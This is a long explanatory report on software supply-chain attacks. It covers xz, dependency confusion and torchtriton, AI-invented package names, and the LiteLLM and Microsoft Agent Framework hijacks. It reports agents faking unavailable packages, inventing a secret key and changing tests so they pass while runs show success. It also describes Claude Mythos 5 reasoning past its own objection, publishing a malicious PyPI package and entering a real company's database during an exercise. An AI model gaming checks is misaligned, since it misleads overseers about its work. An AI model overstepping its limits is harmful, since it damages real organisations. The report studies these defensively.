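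*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) looks for warning signs in both the code and the relationships between contributors. It includes the pressure on Collin, which Nealon's searches could not detect because it took place on a mailing list. Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to watch for similar signs themselves, such as strangers who recommend each other, requests for maintainer rights from people with little history, and false urgency. An automated system could check many more projects for these signs, but it may not be able to tell an impatient user from a fake one, because both may write the same email.

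Przymus and Durieux expect AI to make this problem worse, because language models can produce believable contributions with little effort. Jia Tan appears to have used grammar checkers and translation software to find easy work, and coding agents can now do such work in minutes. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person, so that nobody earns trust for work they did not do. This would depend on contributors admitting that they used a tool, and they often don't.

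### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and it is unclear whether the name belonged to one person or several. Fortune (2024) considered a state-sponsored operation probable. The patience and skill involved are consistent with that but don't prove it. Mastronardi wrote in July 2026 that the attacker remained unknown and might never be found.

Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer. He thought this less likely, because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on various mailing lists over several weeks.

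The role of some other accounts is also uncertain. An account called Hans Jansen contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, then returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the malicious release. Cox found no other trace of this person online, but Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the 2023 code was part of the plan or a genuine improvement.

The purpose of the change that disabled another security feature is also unknown. The change had nothing to do with remote logins, so the attacker may have been preparing something else. Collin has promised an article about how the backdoor got into the releases and what others can learn from it, but has not said when it will be ready.

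## Dependency confusion, PyTorch's 2022 compromise and invented package names

Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years before releasing a backdoor. An attacker who exploits package names can skip that work by registering a name that other people's installers will request from a public registry.

### How an installer finds a package

When pip installs a package or one of its dependencies, it looks up the name in an index, a registry's list of its packages, and downloads the newest suitable version. It uses PyPI's index unless the developer chooses another. The name doesn't prove who made the package, because anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

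Many companies keep internal packages on a private index and set pip to search it as well as PyPI. If both have a package with the same name, pip installs the one with the higher version number, as Willison (2021) noted. In a dependency confusion attack, an outsider who learns an internal package's name publishes a different package on PyPI with the same name and a higher version number, and the company's machines may install that one instead. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the same problem with the usual installers for JavaScript and Ruby.

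### Alex Birsan's tests

Alex Birsan, a security researcher, made the problem widely known in February 2021. According to SecurityWeek, in the second half of 2020 he had found hundreds of JavaScript package names that nobody had claimed on npm and uploaded his own code under them. When a company's machine installed one of his packages, the code contacted him. More than 35 organisations were vulnerable, most with over 1,000 employees. About 75% of the contacts came from npm packages, because internal JavaScript package names were easier to find.

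According to Duo's *keeping dependencies straight in the software supply chain*, the companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Netflix, Tesla and Uber, had given permission for such tests. Birsan earned $130,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. Apple, PayPal and Shopify each paid $30,000.

Others copied the method. TechBeacon's *Lesson from supply chain attacks* reports that more than 275 packages named after companies' private components appeared on npm within the week. Because they were identical to Birsan's test packages, many of the people who published them were probably also hoping for bounties. Birsan said he had expected both bug hunters and criminals to follow him and could not control what they did.

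The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source projects, keeps a catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Its entry *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* blames how companies had configured their installers and describes the cause as closest to "negligence". That seems a little harsh, since the risky setting looks harmless and works for years if nobody registers the name. PyTorch's developers were unprepared for the risk of this setting less than two years after Birsan's disclosure.

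### The malicious torchtriton package

PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which are trial versions made from the latest code. In December 2022, these needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own index. Someone then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. PyTorch's notice, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times*, explains that PyPI took precedence, so pip installed the malicious package by default. (Under the rule that Willison describes, it would also have needed the higher version number.)

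The attack affected people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The attacker had not changed PyTorch's own source code.

According to Bitdefender's *pytorch identifies malicious dependency in its nightly build*, the package collected usernames, network addresses and environment variables and sent them to an outside server. It also read and sent files from the user's home directory, including the folder that normally holds SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. Environment variables often include API keys, so a single installation could expose many systems beyond the user's laptop.

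Infosecurity Magazine reports that, as of 1 January, the package had been downloaded more than 2,300 times in the previous week. iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack* cites the security company Snyk's figure of just over 2,700 downloads a week. These counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download a package several times.

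PyTorch told users to uninstall the affected packages and install a newer build. According to iTnews, PyTorch also replaced torchtriton with a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and transfer ownership of the old name.

The uploader of torchtriton said that it "was not intended to be malicious" and was meant to find vulnerable companies and warn them, according to TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise*. Some experts doubted this, because an ethical hacker would have had no reason to take SSH keys and password files. Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader later claimed to have deleted the data. Users could not check that claim, so the only safe course was to replace any key the package might have read.

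Attackers still use dependency confusion. *Malicious Code Digest 83* (2026), from the security company Xygeni, reports a wave of such packages aimed at cryptocurrency software in August 2026.

### Package names that AI models invent

Torchtriton was a real package before the attacker copied its name, but AI models also suggest names that have never belonged to any package. If an attacker registers such a name, anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Coding agents make it more dangerous because they can choose a package and install it, sometimes before a person has seen its name.

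In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) found 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. About 45% of these changes added a package.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented package names. The researchers gave 16 models programming questions in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Only about 7% of the output contained an explicit command to install a package, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the original task required. They then compared the answers with lists of every package on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names.

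An attacker benefits most from names that a model invents repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Most of the distinct invented names (81%) were never produced by a second model.

Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry, and repeated the check at least 12 hours later. The newer models invented fewer names than the average model in 2024, but about as many as the best commercial models of that time.

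Some other current models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, some of them very small (the smallest had 1.3 billion weights).

| Study | Models | Package names that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Three commercial GPT models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models | 21.7% |
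| Churilov | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.6% to 5.0%, depending on the model |
| Djire and colleagues | Eight models, some very small | 24.7% (Python) |

Churilov concludes that the gap between leading commercial and open models has closed. This conclusion rests on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which invented 4.8% of its package names. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study, so the old gap may have had more to do with size than with openness. A developer who runs a small model on a laptop may still face something like the old rates.

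These rates depend on how researchers count. Churilov's earlier versions gave 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct code as wrong. In Python, the name used in code can differ from the package's name (opencv-python is imported as cv2). Djire and colleagues would have reported 32.3% instead of 24.7% if they had counted Python's built-in modules as invented packages.

Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. About half of these names were one character away from a real package. The questions may have been in the newer models' training data, which could make the measured rates too low. The study tested models answering a single question, without tools for searching a registry, and did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

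A model may also accept an invented name from its user. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by asking for help with a package that did not exist, and 16 went along with the request. One of them supplied an installation command, a list of settings and a security tip. In another test, the model with the lowest error rate in the study attributed a non-existent package to Microsoft, which would give a developer less reason to check.

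### What agents do when a package is unavailable

An agent that can't install a package may write a substitute and carry on. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, studied this with projects that needed packages the agents couldn't get. One package, for example, was on a private server that required a password. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement or changed the tests.

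With one system, SetupX, the agent wrote a fake package in all 16 runs where no rule forbade it. Matter then instructed the agent not to use substitutes and to report the problem instead, but it still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. In a separate experiment on a real project, the agent could not find a secret key that a security check needed, so it invented one and changed the test to match.

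These substitutes don't give an outsider access, but they can hide that the software doesn't work. The systems marked most of these runs as successful. Matter got better results with a simpler agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models tested this way cheated in any of the 16 runs.

### Real packages in old or vulnerable versions

A coding agent can also choose the right package but an old version with known security flaws. No attacker has to register anything, and checking that the package exists doesn't reduce the risk because the package is genuine.

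Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, reported in 2025 that 44% to 49% of the dependencies imported by coding agents had known vulnerabilities, depending on the model. The company considered only about one in five recommended versions safe, meaning neither invented nor vulnerable, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*. The safe share rose to 57% when the agents had security tools.

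Singla and colleagues found a much lower rate in real pull requests, where agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%) and people did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). The study counted only flaws that were public when the contributor opened the pull request, and a later scan of the same versions would find more. It also looked at changes to existing projects, where an agent can see which versions are already in use. These differences may explain part of the gap with Endor Labs' figures, but probably not all of it. The results from real pull requests are a better guide to what maintainers can expect.

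These results are less useful for comparing agents with people because, as Singla and colleagues warn, the two groups may have had different tasks. The agents' pull requests introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people's pull requests fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. However, people's pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for the agents', so many of the people's were probably large updates meant to replace old packages.

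More worryingly, the vulnerable versions that agents chose tended to be harder to fix than those people chose. A safe version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, but in 37% of the agents' cases, moving to a safe version meant a major upgrade, which can break existing code. For people, the figure was 13%.

Newer agents often avoid old versions by letting the installer choose. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks across six types of package, three times each. They counted a version as outdated if it kept the project from getting the latest release. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

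Neither agent chose an outdated version from PyPI or npm, because they mostly used commands that look up the newest release. Both chose outdated versions in every run that involved GitHub Actions, a service many projects use to run automated checks. GitHub Actions has no such command, and the agents wrote version numbers from memory. A Python machine learning project's workflow files may therefore need more attention than its package list. The samples were small, though, with only 21 valid PyPI runs for Opus and 23 for DeepSeek.

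An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and some of the agents' choices were deliberate. For example, one project had to work with an old version of Java, and both agents usually chose an older release that supported it. The newest release can also be dangerous if an attacker has just hijacked the package, so some projects pin, or fix, the versions they install.

### How much harm is documented

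The torchtriton attack is the clearest case of harm in machine learning, because private data left users' machines without their permission. Birsan's tests reached more companies, but those companies had agreed to them.

The evidence of harm from invented names is much weaker. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a researcher named Lanyado registered an invented name, and other people downloaded the package and made their own software depend on it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered react-codeshift, a name that AI agents had repeatedly put into code. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports that 237 GitHub repositories downloaded it within weeks. A repository can't install software by itself, so the number probably reflects how far the name had spread, not how many machines ran the package. Both tests show that people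 or agents will use an invented name once somebody registers it.

*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, July 2026) described a related attack on popular AI assistants. In a demonstration, researchers used it to run code on a user's machine, but no botnet had formed.

A real campaign followed in August, when nearly 800 malicious packages appeared on npm. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) raised the count to 846. The packages could steal data and give an attacker remote control of a computer. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware said the names appeared to be either AI inventions or randomly generated imitations of real names, according to The Hacker News' *nearly 800 malicious npm packages* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) describes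 them only as imitations of well-known packages, and the link to AI models is unproven.

Churilov offers the best estimate of how often attackers register invented names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models suggested them, someone had registered 25 about six months later. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Researchers and security companies also register such names to keep them from attackers, so a registration doesn't prove bad intent.

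The day after Churilov privately reported the names that all five models had invented, the list went online by mistake and stayed public for six months. Attackers did not rush to use it. Only one of the 104 names on the corrected list was registered in that time, about the same rate as for unpublished names. However, the comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

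The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages. Some may have been misspellings of popular package names that both people and models make. npm has replaced 13 of these packages with placeholders so that nobody else can use their names.

Neither Churilov's search nor the reports on the August campaign identify anyone who installed malware because an AI model had invented a package name. Victims might not know why their agent chose a package, so some cases could have gone unnoticed. But on the public evidence, invented names have done less damage than confusion over one real package name did in the PyTorch compromise of December 2022.

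Attackers can also try to make AI models recommend real malicious packages. 張 reports that a group linked to North Korea has done this since September 2025, using convincing documentation. An AI agent can also be the attacker, as when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package in 2026.

### Defences for package names

The owner of an internal package can reserve its name on the public registry, as PyTorch did after the attack. This takes little effort but protects only the names the owner thinks to reserve. On npm, a company can also put its packages in a scope, a prefix that only it can use, but PyPI has no scopes.

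Registries can block names that AI models often invent. PyPI told Churilov that its list of prohibited names and its rules on similar spellings already blocked many of the names in the April report, but left 41 open to registration. On npm, the security company Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 reported names. Registries could block these too, but each new model may invent different ones.

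A more direct remedy for dependency confusion is to tell the installer exactly where to look. According to CNCF's entry, pip users can name a single index instead of adding a second one. PyPI then can't supply a package with the same name, unless the chosen index itself fetches missing packages from PyPI.

Agents may not choose safe sources on their own. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that agents questioned suspicious package names far more often than untrusted sources, although the same models recognised the danger when asked. A short security instruction and an automatic check before each installation together closed most of the gap.

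Such a check works best outside the model, where the agent can't skip it. Sharma and colleagues built one that looks up each package in its registry and blocks the agent's edit if the package is outdated or doesn't exist. When they told Claude Code to add a non-existent package without looking it up, the agent tried to, but the check blocked the edit. In the main test, 93% of Opus's runs that involved an outdated package ended with the latest release, as did 96% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek sometimes treated the corrections as a possible attack because they mentioned versions newer than its training data.

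Giving a model information about real packages before it answers also helped in tests by Djire and colleagues, cutting the average rate of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%. But according to Sharma and colleagues, it reduced invented names in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and programming language.

Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered the name. The package may also be harmless but not the one the programmer needs. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that researchers had listed as invented and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is tabula-py. The tabula package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012.

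A package's history is more useful. A rule against installing packages less than a month old would have stopped the malicious torchtriton, which PyTorch reported within days of its upload. But the rule would have allowed tabula, an old package with a different purpose from the one the user wanted, and the malicious xz releases, which came from a project with a long and genuine history. To avoid installing the wrong package, as with tabula, someone has to read the package's description or follow the installation instructions on the intended project's website.

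## Hijacked releases of AI packages: LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework

A user can choose the correct package and still install malicious code if an attacker has gained the ability to publish under the project's name. The attacker uploads a new version straight to the registry without changing the source code that reviewers read. Attackers hijacked LiteLLM in March 2026 and Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026. Developers use both packages to build AI applications.

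### How LiteLLM lost control of its releases

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a common way to send requests to many companies' AI models. According to PyPI, it is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. It is an attractive target because it often has access to API keys for several AI companies. Many people have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it, because other AI projects depend on it. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists the experiment tracker MLflow and the coding agent OpenHands among these projects.

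On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM within 15 minutes. Both searched for passwords and keys and sent them to a server that did not belong to the project. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which Integrity360 describes as financially motivated.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its own software. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised version because it did not specify which version to use. All the build steps shared one environment, which also contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner did not need these credentials but could read them. With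 them, the attackers could upload packages to PyPI without using LiteLLM's build system.

Pinning Trivy to a known version would probably have kept the compromised one out. Running the scanner in its own environment would have protected the credentials even if the compromised version had been installed. Both measures are easy, but developers may not think of a security scanner as a risk.

FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, concluded in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts as well as the publishing credentials. It reported that the owner's GitHub account closed the public report of the attack as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam, which would have made it hard for users to find a warning on the project's own page.

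The same Trivy compromise led to malicious releases of a second Python package, telnyx, according to PyPI.

### How long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available

Sources differ widely on how long the malicious versions were on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, while Snyk gives about three hours. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

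PyPI's figure is the most reliable, and the 40-minute figure cannot be right if PyPI's other times are correct. It would put the quarantine at about 11:20, but PyPI received its first report at 11:58 at the earliest, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. The difference matters to anyone who installed LiteLLM around noon that day and wants to know whether to replace their keys, though LiteLLM's notice also tells users to check any installation made before 16:00.

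Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. As with torchtriton in 2022, the number of victims is unknown.

People were at risk if they installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or installed another package that depended on LiteLLM without specifying one. LiteLLM states that users of its official Docker image, which bundles the program with its dependencies, were not affected because the image specifies the version of each dependency. People who installed from the source code on GitHub were also safe. In the xz attack, too, people who built from the public repository did not get the working backdoor.

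FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed one of the company's machines and an engineer investigated. The xz backdoor was also discovered through its side effects. A hijacked release without such side effects could stay up longer, although FutureSearch was not alone in noticing a problem with LiteLLM, since PyPI received 13 reports in all.

PyPI handled telnyx differently. Reports from a group of trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but this took 1 hour and 57 minutes from the first report, compared with 1 hour and 12 minutes for LiteLLM. The system may have had to wait for enough trusted researchers to report the package.

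After the attack, LiteLLM paused releases, replaced its credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's security investigators. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code and found no sign of tampering. By 30 March, it had released a clean version from a rebuilt system that keeps the build steps separate.

### Two malicious releases of Agent Framework in 33 minutes

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The hijacked package, agent-framework, mainly installs the toolkit's other packages and contains little code of its own. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) puts its downloads at about 192,000 a month.

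SafeDep, a security company that automatically scans new packages, flagged both malicious versions. The times below come from SafeDep and from KIberblick's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026), a German news report that cites the security company StepSecurity.

| Time on 17 November 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.1 |
| 20:57 | SafeDep flags it as malicious |
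| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.2, with the same purpose |
| 21:12 | SafeDep flags it as malicious |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines it |

The two versions were available for a total of about 39 minutes, much less than in the LiteLLM attack. But the attacker could still publish after the first version was quarantined, and the second appeared about two minutes later. A temporary block on all new releases of the package would have prevented the second release, but with such blocks, a false report could delay a genuine security fix.

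On 25 November, Taylor (2026) reported for Microsoft in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* that someone had uploaded both versions without authorisation and that both contained code that steals credentials. The malicious code was in the published packages but not in the source repository, and Microsoft's other Agent Framework packages were not affected. Taylor does not explain how the attacker was able to publish them.

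Microsoft had nevertheless taken the source repository offline, and Taylor wrote that it would stay offline until the company was confident it was safe. This suggests Microsoft had not yet ruled out a wider intrusion. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) quotes an earlier Microsoft statement that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content". The repository of ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running AI models, was also offline, but neither Microsoft nor the researchers had linked it to the attack.

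The best clue to the cause is a PyPI account created on the day of the attack. SafeDep found that this account had the right to publish agent-framework and five related packages. It probably uploaded the malicious versions, but PyPI does not show who uploads a file. Nobody has explained how a new account gained these rights, which it still had on 18 November.

Microsoft advised users who had not installed a malicious version to stay on version 1.26.0, or to specify exact versions of the individual packages they need. Staying on 1.26.0 does not fully protect users, because that version accepts newer releases of four of the packages that the suspicious account could publish. None of the four had a new release between the attack and SafeDep's report. A lock file would protect users if a new release appeared.

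The number of victims is unknown here too. At the package's usual rate, users would download it about 170 times in 39 minutes. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, found that the attacker's collection point had received at most 50 submissions of stolen data, and some machines may have sent more than one.

These numbers are tiny compared with LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads, but even a few victims could matter a great deal, because one build server may have access to a company's whole cloud account or to the credentials for publishing its packages. The malicious code mainly targeted credentials for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and for automated build systems. It also collected OpenAI keys and Hugging Face tokens.

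Taylor therefore tells anyone who installed either version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean copy. Removing a release from PyPI does not remove it from machines that already downloaded it, or from the private copies of PyPI that many companies keep.

Attackers had hijacked another Microsoft package, durabletask, in May 2026 with a stolen token. Neither SafeDep nor Read found evidence linking the two attacks.

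### Signs that a release is not genuine

Read found that Microsoft's repository had no release matching version 1.26.1, just as LiteLLM's had none for its malicious versions. An automatic comparison of PyPI with each repository could have flagged the mismatches within minutes, but few users would think to check by hand before installing an update.

Users of agent-framework could not identify the malicious versions by their lack of signed attestations, because Microsoft's genuine version 1.26.0 had none either. A missing attestation is easier to notice if a project attaches one to every release.

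PyPI recommends trusted publishing partly for this reason, and LiteLLM and telnyx have both adopted it since the attacks. Its short-lived credentials would probably have helped LiteLLM, which stored long-lived credentials where the compromised scanner could read them. No one can judge whether they would have helped Agent Framework until Microsoft or PyPI explains how the new account got its rights.

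### How trusted publishing failed on npm

In October 2026, GitHub fixed a serious flaw in npm's trusted publishing system. npm identified a project's repository by its name, but someone else can claim a GitHub name after its owner gives it up. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026), anyone who claimed an abandoned name could publish the packages linked to it.

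The flaw affected more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million combined downloads. Bloom Security, which reported the flaw, said an attacker would not have needed to steal any credentials, according to Spcnet.it's *npm Trusted Publishing sotto attacco* (2026). Maintainers could therefore have lost control of a package even if their passwords and tokens were secure. GitHub now cancels links between a package and a repository if nobody validates them within 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

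This flaw is not a good reason to go back to long-lived tokens, because GitHub could correct it for every npm package at once, whereas each project has to find and replace its own stolen tokens. But it shows that trusted publishing moves some of the risk from the maintainer's credentials to the registry's record of who owns what.

Attackers have also published malicious packages with valid provenance, the verifiable record of which source and build process produced a package. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten such releases of one npm package in August 2026. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case from September. The record can be accurate in such cases because an attacker who gains control of the project's normal build process can use it to produce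 a malicious package. Similarly, the signature on the malicious xz releases was genuine.

### What coding agents change

Most of what went wrong in these attacks has little to do with AI. Attackers were stealing publishing credentials, and developers were installing the latest version of every package, long before coding agents existed. LiteLLM and Microsoft do not report that the attackers used AI, and the hijacks would have worked just as well if people had written all the code in both projects.

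Agents make it easier to install a package without noticing. FutureSearch's machine received the malicious version of LiteLLM because a plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor, indirectly depended on the package. Nobody at the company had decided to install that version. FutureSearch does not say that an AI model chose the package, and ordinary software also fetches dependencies this way. The case is therefore good evidence that packages can be installed with little human attention, but not that an agent used bad judgment.

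Sharma and colleagues observed that agents tend to fetch the newest release from PyPI, a habit that may make a hijack more dangerous. An agent that sets up fresh environments many times a day also has more chances to install a bad version during the few hours it is available. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) also considers how AI coding tools could amplify supply-chain attacks.

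PyPI suggests setting installers to ignore very recent releases, for example those less than three days old, a precaution that works for both agents and people. The LiteLLM and Agent Framework hijacks were both over within three hours, well within that window. The setting needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

Agents in build systems pose a different risk. LiteLLM lost its credentials through a scanner, but an AI agent in the same environment would have had the same access to them. An agent may also be easier for outsiders to influence. PyPI warns maintainers about automated steps that outsiders can trigger with text they control, such as the title of a pull request, and an agent that reviews pull requests has to read such text. Projects should therefore not give these agents access to publishing credentials, whatever model they use.

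In June 2026, attackers added malicious files to Microsoft repositories, according to StepSecurity. Some of the files targeted AI coding agents, and another worked through an ordinary code editor without an agent. The attackers used the account of a contributor whose credentials had also been used in an attack on PyPI in May.

Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM malware to PyPI, used Claude to investigate it and later published the transcripts. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes the part where Claude examined a fresh download in an isolated environment and confirmed that the malicious version was still on PyPI. Claude also suggested the address for reporting it.

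## The malicious Python package that Claude Mythos 5 published

As far as anyone knows, people carried out the attacks in the last three sections. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious package on PyPI during a security exercise, and 15 real computer systems ran it. Anthropic had a complete record of what the model did and wrote, but still changed its explanation within six weeks.

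### What happened in the exercise

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack before it releases them. In one kind of test, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, built the challenge that went wrong, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026).

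The machines in the exercise could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, but the instructions told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. They also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

In the fictional network, the model found a company's setup guide for new developers, which included a step to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model worked out that if it published a package under that name, the company's systems would install it. The attack resembles dependency confusion, except that there was no private package to imitate.

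The model settled on this plan within its first 70 actions but needed more than 1,300 further ones to carry it out. It used most of these to gain the ability to publish on the real PyPI, then released three versions of a malicious package.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials during this check, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. A security scanner was also the weak point in the LiteLLM attack. When the model published the package, it was not targeting this company and had no information that the company existed. It was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

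Anthropic did not notice any of this for almost a week. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 records of its past tests for similar cases. By 24 July, it had found the PyPI incident and two others in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

### The package's name and its time on PyPI

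Anthropic did not name the package in July. A researcher, Boyd, worked out that it was mlflow-ui, which resembles the name of the experiment tracker MLflow. Hakan (2026) describes in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, how he checked this against public download figures and PyPI's log. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also attributes the package to an Anthropic agent in a misconfigured test environment.

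Accounts of how long the package was available range from 18 to 90 minutes. In July, Anthropic said it was available for roughly an hour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, gave about 90 minutes, but Anthropic corrected this to less than an hour the next day. Hakan found in PyPI's log that PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication.

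The 90-minute figure is therefore wrong, and the other two are compatible if PyPI quarantined the package first and removed it later. Users can't install a quarantined package, so 18 minutes is probably the best estimate of how long they were at risk. PyPI acted faster than it did with LiteLLM or the first malicious release of Agent Framework.

Anthropic says PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an Austrian news report, credits a security expert from Vienna who spotted the malware and warned others. Both may be right, because researchers' reports can trigger an automatic quarantine, as they did with telnyx.

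The pip installer downloaded mlflow-ui 19 times that day, which is consistent with Anthropic's count of 15 systems. Hakan reports that the real MLflow package had about 778,000 downloads the same day. He calculates that the attack could have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials if 1% of those users had installed the wrong package, but the 1% is an assumption with no evidence behind it. The model took the name from the setup guide and did not choose it to trick MLflow users. Still, if PyPI had left a package with a name like this up for months, people could have installed it by mistake and had their credentials stolen.

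### Anthropic's changing explanation

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). The company argued that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because the model believed they were part of the exercise.

This explanation relied on the reasoning the model wrote before each action. Early in the exercise, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and it took the machines' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. Later, when security scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

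Other early comments also focused on the test itself. McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, drew the same lesson as he had from OpenAI's incident, which he considered mainly a failure of containment. Willison (2026) called tests of models' hacking skills "a spectacularly risky business" and urged every AI company to monitor them closely.

In July, Anthropic already considered it a fault that Mythos 5 had gone to such lengths, whatever the model believed. Needing to go that far would probably have made a human participant realize that the package registry was real. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, went further and named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness. It also faulted the test, because someone told that there is no internet has some reason to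 doubt that the internet they see is real.

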